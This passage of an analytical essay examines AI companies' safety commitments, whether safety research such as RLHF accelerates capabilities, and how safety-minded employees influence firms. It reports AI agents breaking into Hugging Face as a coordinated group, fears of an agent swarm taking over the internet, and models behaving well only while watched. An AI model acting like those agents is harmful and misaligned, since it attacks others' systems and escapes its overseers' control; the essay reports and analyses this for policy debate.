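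The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. The third was that Anthropic could not meet the strictest standards by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher standards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said, correctly, that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

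In place of the old commitment, Anthropic must publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and publicly grade its progress toward them. It must also report every three to six months on the risks its models pose, with outside review in some circumstances. Karnofsky argues that ambitious goals a company can reach will get more out of its staff than impossible ones. This may be true of ordinary safety work, but such goals don't replace a promise to stop, which mattered most if that work failed.

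Mikhail Samin, who runs a small AI safety organisation, had already argued in late 2025 that nobody should trust Anthropic unless its governance changed. He complained that its leaders had encouraged the belief that they would not push the frontier. He also accused them of weakening the company's scaling policy bit by bit, often without announcing it clearly. An early version committed the company to define the next level of safeguards before its models reached the current one, but a later version dropped this commitment. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model that needed stricter security, Anthropic changed the policy so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. Samin thinks commitments are worth very little if a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

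Anthropic's reasons and Samin's criticisms are compatible. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the security standard meant, and that protecting models from expert employees with authorised access was never realistic in the time available. If so, Anthropic had published a standard it could not meet, then lowered it just before it applied. The change may have been sensible, but it would have looked the same to outsiders if the company had simply put its product first. Samin's argument became stronger three months later, when Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause. By July 2026 the policy had reached *Version 3.4* (2026).

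GovAI preferred honesty to commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice, but it feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, reversing the race to the top. Other companies could have done so, but OpenAI had acted before Anthropic. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies had therefore made their caution depend on what competitors did, like the teams in Armstrong's model. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have kept a stronger promise if Anthropic had, because Anthropic never had to make a serious sacrifice to keep its own.

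### The September call and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for his September call to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

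Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the argument that late years of delay are worth far more for safety than early ones were. The view may be right, even though it is convenient for someone who spent the early years building models.

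His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

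Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

Altman's reply is the clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic. The safeguard was specific, and Altman replied within hours and credited the idea to Amodei. But he also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks, and the company had called for stronger outside oversight three days before the essay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) traces the debate to early June, when Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development, and to the employees' petition in July. After the attack by its own agents, OpenAI might have made some promise that autumn even without Anthropic, but it probably wouldn't have made this one on that day.

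Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make the dangers worse. But he objected to letting the companies regulate themselves, and noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can gain from a slowdown that keeps competitors in their current positions. That would explain Amodei's enthusiasm better than Altman's, since OpenAI was behind, though both companies would benefit if smaller competitors found it harder to catch up.

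Governments were less welcoming. President Trump refused to back a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had partly invited this criticism by also writing in his essay about keeping America's lead. In the race model, enmity between the teams makes them less cautious. An American company that asks China to cooperate while promising that America will stay ahead is unlikely to reduce that enmity much.

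### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary and adds no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and noted that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord may have spread that practice to companies that would have ignored a request from Anthropic, but it did not slow any company down.

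Anthropic's delay to its next model, announced at the end of November, will last at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

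This is the first delay in this record that postpones the training of a more powerful model rather than the sale of a finished one. Outsiders can't confirm it because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody else saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, before it presented the decision to the public as leadership on safety. It had released new models in September and November, and its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Whether it did so to calm the race is harder to know, since it also wanted to protect a very valuable model from thieves.

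Six weeks is a small delay in any case. If each lost year adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, a six-week delay by the whole industry would reduce the risk by a little over a tenth of a point, provided the industry used the time as well as any other. When one company waits alone, the effect on the date is smaller because the others continue, so a delay of this length matters mainly if others copy it.

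Anthropic also adopted a "speed limit". For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, to require testing, and to let the government block unsafe models. So Anthropic has asked Congress to impose the most demanding of these restraints on all companies equally. This is consistent with its view that it can't stop alone, but a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much would propose the same thing. Only Anthropic's support for an actual bill, at some sacrifice to itself, could distinguish these motives.

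No binding limit on the pace of AI had followed by early December. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, and Casar answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei agrees that the public should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, but still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

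Even the safeguard that OpenAI copied within hours has turned out to be weaker than promised. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. He describes Anthropic as running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks the second race doesn't make up for the first, because he considers even the best current practices far from adequate. Someone who expects those practices to be nearly good enough could be glad, given the same record, that Anthropic joined.

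## Whether safety research also advances capabilities

Rival companies copy a safety method most readily when it also improves their products. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is unsafe to rely on and bad for business, so fixing it helps with both problems. The product then sells better, and the revenue and new investors pay for a more powerful model. Safety research can therefore bring dangerous AI closer even when it doesn't itself make a model more capable.

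The most disputed example is Christiano's method of training on human feedback, known in full as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Learning from what people prefer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as points in a video game. This is hard to apply to a task like scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to write a formula for doing it well. A program may also earn a high reward in a way its designers never wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge the behaviour instead. Their method repeats three steps:

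1. The program acts, and a person compares two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which clips people will pick.
3. The program practises whatever earns a high score from the reward model.

If the reward model gives two clips the scores R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. The reward model can score behaviour that nobody has watched, so training needs little human feedback. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of it.

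The six researchers, who included Legg and Amodei, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They cited the worry that an AI system's objectives might not match human values. In the same introduction they wrote that their approach could extend the reach of machine learning, so they saw from the start that it could serve both safety and capabilities. Other researchers had trained programs on human ratings since at least 2011, but only on much simpler tasks.

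Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023. He wrote that more ambitious plans for alignment also depend on learning from slow, expensive human judgements, and that most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought this impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people would move on to the harder problems. In 2018, his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models.

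*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the language model was then trained to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version trained the same way with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. When answering from a given text, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

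The final stage of training took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, this kind of work was better value than building larger models. They considered the low cost good news for safety, since companies are reluctant to adopt a method that makes their models expensive or worse at other tasks. But a model trained to follow instructions also follows bad ones, and when asked to be as biased as possible, theirs produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

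### Christiano's estimate and his critics

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way, starting from a newer model. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate that it had 100 million users within two months. Meta had released a chatbot called Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it after complaints that it made up historical events. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* presents human feedback as the difference between the two. The comparison is imperfect because Meta trained Galactica mainly on scientific writing and offered it as a tool for researchers.

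Christiano still thought the work was justified. He argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating, and that few people will listen to warnings about the flaws of a method nobody has tried. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because models that imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He compared holding back such work to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would make the public oppose new ones.

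In a footnote added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. This might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

A few days is a substantial loss for one person's work to cause. If 3,000 safety researchers are active when powerful AI arrives, losing three days means losing about 25 researcher-years of work. To make up for that, Christiano would need to have contributed about six times as much to safety in those four years as an average researcher. This is plausible because so many others built on his method, but the estimate of a few days is his own, and he had reason to want it to be low.

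Habryka replied in the comments on the essay that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said the only other company focused on capabilities that had set up the method was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra research money. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He said people would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared, if not before.

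The experiment by Ouyang and colleagues gives Habryka some support. About 73 percent of the time, people preferred the model trained with RLHF to one that had only imitated good examples, which is a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. Another argument in the comments concerned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, its behaviour suggested that the alternatives were not good enough to sell, but that premise was an outsider's guess.

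The two sides were closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that figure and thought such an increase might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated the total effect of the decision to release ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives roughly three to ten weeks, though Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

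These figures are far below the three to seven years by which OpenAI may have brought forward a product like ChatGPT. Christiano and Habryka estimated the effect on the timing of powerful AI, and they took GPT-3 as given.

One reader objected that if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved little for safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot. He was right, but his argument applies equally to the harm the work did by advancing capabilities.

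### The "safetywashing" study

RLHF is a single case, and an unusually successful one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined more broadly whether the benchmarks, or standard tests, used in safety research measure anything except general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

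They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into a single capability score for each model. The score weighted the tests to capture the largest differences between models, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

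The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is barely distinct from them. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 0.82 |
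| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Supervising AI on very hard questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. One was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues noted that this line of research was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Developers now routinely use GPQA to show how capable their models are.

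The result can also depend on the choice of measure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the correlation for another was only 0.20.

The study found that more capable models score higher on many safety benchmarks, but this doesn't mean that research on the problems they test makes models more capable. A high correlation between capabilities and scores on a benchmark may even be a reason to work on something else, since ordinary progress will probably solve the problem. But a benchmark isn't necessarily good just because the correlation is low.

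The models in the study are now old, and later results are more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and confirmed that some safety benchmarks, including several on ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability than to one another. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, more capable models tended to do worse. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently, which makes it hard to say whether "safety" as a whole rises with capability.

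Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, are also mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and avoiding dangerous actions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether an agent's past behaviour was unsafe. Models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated strongly with how well they judged overall (0.71), but only weakly with how well they recognised harmless behaviour (0.16). The.second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, which shows that small samples can mislead. They also found that a program answering "unsafe" every time would outscore five of the 21 models on the test's main measure.

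### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, might reveal that a model is deceiving people, but engineers could use the same knowledge to build better networks. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. Later that year a group based largely at Stanford, which was trying to design a faster alternative to the transformer, used tasks based on this kind of pattern-copying to find out what its designs lacked.

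Soares argued in April 2023 that interpretability researchers should be prepared to keep their results private if they began to make real progress. The same month, two safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, proposed deciding case by case. Researchers would publish most work widely but would first show a few trusted people anything likely to help developers.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check private results or build on them, and students can't learn from them. Researchers at a frontier company would still have their own findings, but independent safety researchers wouldn't have access to them. The field mostly kept publishing, and transformers remained the standard design, so the Stanford example shows that the risk is real but not that much harm has resulted.

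### Evaluations and forecasts

A good test of dangerous abilities can also help a developer improve those abilities. If a computer can mark the answers, the developer can let a model attempt similar problems millions of times and reward it for each success. Similarly, an estimate of how fast AI will improve can help investors decide how much to spend on chips as well as help governments prepare.

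Epoch AI, a research institute founded in 2022 with support from Open Philanthropy, is known for tracking the computing power behind AI models. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems, of which the best models could solve fewer than 2 percent. In December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

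Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have insisted on the right to tell them. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems and that Epoch was withholding some of them as a check. Even if OpenAI kept its word, it had gained a precise measure of progress on a skill it wanted to improve.

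In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can practise office and computer tasks, and its stated goal is to automate all work. This was especially unwelcome to people who had valued Epoch's research as a contribution to safety. But the founders had openly disagreed with much of the safety community about how dangerous AI was, and they thought automation would make people much richer. Working at Epoch gave them expertise and a reputation, as a job at a university or a bank might have. Funding people to understand AI progress doesn't ensure that they will want to slow it.

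### Differential development

In 2002 Bostrom proposed that, since people can rarely stop a technology for good, they should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones. For example, a vaccine should come before the engineered virus it protects against. Applied to AI, this principle of differential development favours research that does more for safety than for capabilities, but people disagree about how to tell which research does.

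Ren and colleagues propose looking for methods that raise safety scores by more than a general improvement in the model would. A researcher can check this by measuring a model's safety and general ability before and after applying a method. This check is useful for technical work, but it doesn't measure the commercial effect that made RLHF controversial, because a method can double a model's sales without changing its test scores.

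Another test compares how much a project adds to each field, relative to the field's size. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on safety research and $200 billion on capabilities research. A project worth $1 million to each adds 1 percent to safety and 0.0005 percent to capabilities. Nearly any project with some value for safety passes this test, which is a good reason to distrust it. If safety research is decades behind, a small percentage gain won't let it catch up, and even a slight acceleration of capabilities leaves it less time.

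Safety research can also be judged by whether companies would do it anyway. On this view, safety researchers should leave the flaws that annoy customers to the companies and study failures that customers won't notice, such as a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Christiano partly agreed, writing that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research and that researchers should be able to name an important failure their work will help prevent.

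The most direct test is to apply the break-even calculation to a single project. If each lost year adds one percentage point of extinction risk, a project that brings powerful AI forward by a day has to reduce the risk by about 0.003 points in other ways. No researcher can measure the acceleration or the risk reduction that precisely, but the calculation shows that a small acceleration can be worth accepting.

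When Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic, he wrote that parts of the safety community had been too fastidious about the risk of speeding up AI, though he saw arguments on both sides. The estimates for RLHF mostly support him. If a method that helped to create ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by days or weeks, an ordinary interpretability paper probably does so by minutes or hours, and withholding it could easily harm safety more than it helps. Caution makes more sense for the rare project that companies would rush to put into their products, but such projects are hard to recognise in advance. Habryka remembered that in their earlier conversations, Christiano had thought it quite unlikely that RLHF would matter as much commercially as it did.

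## What safety-minded employees change, and how jobs and shares affect them

People who do safety research at an AI company can also try to change how the company behaves. They can object to a launch, expose a broken promise or resign. Defenders of these jobs expect a company with many employees who worry about safety to act more carefully when it matters, while critics expect the company to change the employees instead. Since 2023, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly tested these expectations several times.

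### The board that dismissed Altman

The community probably never had more formal power over an AI company than at OpenAI in November 2023. Six people sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company, and Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counts three of them as having deep ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a director of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main charities. Adam D'Angelo's ties were looser, coming mostly through his friendship and business with Moskovitz. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

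On 17 November these three and Sutskever dismissed Altman. They reportedly believed that he had misled them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes an allegation that Altman falsely told one director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and Sutskever reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. The dispute was therefore about honesty, not a particular dangerous model, though directors also need to be able to trust what the chief executive tells them in order to oversee safety.

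About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and most threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 after an investigation in which, according to The Washington Post, employees had no confidential way to tell the investigators what they knew.

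The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff wouldn't accept it. According to an early report, the board had not consulted lawyers or communications staff beforehand, so better preparation might have helped. At least four safety-minded employees apparently refused to sign the letter, but one of them, Jan Leike, still called on the board to resign. Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis highlighted "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He had previously argued for putting a trusted director on Anthropic's board.

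### The resignations of 2024

OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team that week and spread its work across the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Transformer counted eight people known for concern about safety who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for leaking.

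Nothing public suggests that the departures won back the computing power or delayed a product. They mainly moved talented people elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, also went there for a time. The team that assessed catastrophic risks also lost two leaders in less than a year, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI announced neither change. If these people had been restraining OpenAI, it was less restrained after they left their roles.

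Insiders did win one clear victory that spring. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, and he said he had given up equity so that he could speak freely. After Vox exposed the terms in May, Altman called them an embarrassment. OpenAI told former employees they could keep their shares and released nearly all of them from the promise.

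This mattered because former employees can't warn anyone if they aren't allowed to speak. But it took a refusal, a leak and a news story to get the concession. OpenAI gave up very little by making it, far less than it would have given up by providing the computing power it had promised.

### A petition with the companies' blessing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, while competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked Washington to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI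 firms calls on US govt*). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as making it possible to slow down later, and the statement did not ask anyone to do so yet.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei, Carlsmith and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed by that evening.

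The petition was far larger than any earlier protest by insiders, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so employees who signed were hardly defying them. Yet 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signers, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but an employee who won't publicly support a request that their employer also supports seems unlikely to oppose that employer in public.

Soares, of MIRI, thought the petition's wording was far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the petition understated the danger, but thought stronger wording would have lost signatures.

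The petition has not yet produced the tools its signatories wanted. The White House accord that followed in September was only "morally binding", in Trump's words (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given large sums to a political group that has tried to weaken state regulation of AI (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*).

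The petition's effect on the companies is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, attributes this partly to growing alarm among staff, but according to Axios, Altman told reporters that the break-in itself had forced OpenAI to stop. OpenAI's pause was short in any case. On 28 August, a month after the petition appeared, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

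### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon also signed the petition. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the kind of work 80,000 Hours tells people to avoid. In early September he resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his explanation of why people keep building something they think could kill everyone. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace and thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.

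Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He thought the risk from present models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best. But he said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that employees worried more the more senior they were.

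Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for those of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the timing was right because voters had turned against data centres over the previous few months. He also warns that people tend to believe a claim they keep seeing, whether or not it is true, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon was correct.

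Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and Amodei called for a slowdown within the week. Coxon deserves only part of the credit, since Anthropic had been asking for a way to pause since June and the break-ins had frightened people before he spoke. But a pretraining researcher probably could not have influenced the debate as much in four months at Anthropic as Coxon did by leaving.

That short stay also limited what he could reveal. He could describe what his colleagues believed, but Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to win would do later. Hubinger's reply made the warning much harder to dismiss as a disgruntled newcomer's complaint, because it came from the company's head of safety research, who had stayed.

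Hubinger's candour is good evidence that Anthropic's safety staff can speak their minds, but weaker evidence that they can change what the company does. One reader of Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic had already complained that many employees seemed to hold such views while the company's lobbying did not reflect them, and urged the employees to raise this with the policy team. Anthropic has since asked for stricter laws and postponed its next large training run, but nobody outside the company knows whether pressure from safety staff contributed.

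### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR and another outside group examine internal records, and METR had published a detailed report at the end of August.

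OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The leaders declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

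The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that someone at OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody specified what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

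In a joint letter, the fired OpenAI safety researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's new model designs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* recounts that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email but told an executive herself.

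Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that builds dangerous technology has good reasons to guard its secrets, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But OpenAI could have given each of them written reasons without publishing them. If Korbak is right that it gave him none, his former colleagues can't know which conversations with evaluators are safe, so they may say less to outsiders even if the dismissals were justified.

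A few weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations to keep embedding outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor models and let safety researchers talk openly with people elsewhere.

The METR investigation is still among the best public examples of what insiders can do. Korbak helped outsiders establish how large the attack was, which they could not have done without the company's records and someone to explain them. He lost his job about five weeks after the report came out.

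Quieter successes may be common. 80,000 Hours credits OpenAI employees with getting the company to make commitments about its political activities, and people at Anthropic did the costly, unglamorous work of building classifiers against bioweapons. An employee who talks a manager out of a reckless launch usually can't tell anyone. But confidentiality also hides failures, so it is no reason to assume that the hidden record is better than the public one.

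### What a job does to the person who takes it

Companies have several ways to influence their critics without firing them, and legal terms are the crudest. Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements before ending the practice in 2024. Before joining, Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish, but few new employees are well known enough to do that.

Colleagues probably influence employees more than their contracts do. In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who owns shares listed the pressures they felt: a social circle at work, a secure and prestigious job, the fear of hurting people's feelings or accidentally saying something wrong, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. All of these can arise without anyone at the company acting improperly.

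The argument there had begun when a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting equity. He was going to help shape Claude's character, and the reader thought that, as a basic precaution, someone in that job should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. The Anthropic employee answered that they had perhaps never thought about their shares when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it is absent.

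The size of the decision may explain much of this disagreement. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares. A safety measure that reduces the company's value by 0.1 percent costs that employee $10,000, which is easy to ignore. If the company left the race and lost 80 percent of its value, the employee would lose $8 million. An employee who had only faced decisions of the first kind could honestly report that shares had never affected their judgement. But the decision that matters most for the argument about working at Anthropic is whether to stop, which is a decision of the second kind.

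The original questioner similarly argued that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular choice, and that honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear. This is why most institutions keep even decent people away from important judgements when they have large conflicts of interest.

Several commenters thought that giving up equity would at least help a person's credibility with the public. It could hurt their credibility inside the company, because an employee who says "this will cost me as much as it costs you" may persuade colleagues better than one with no equity to lose.

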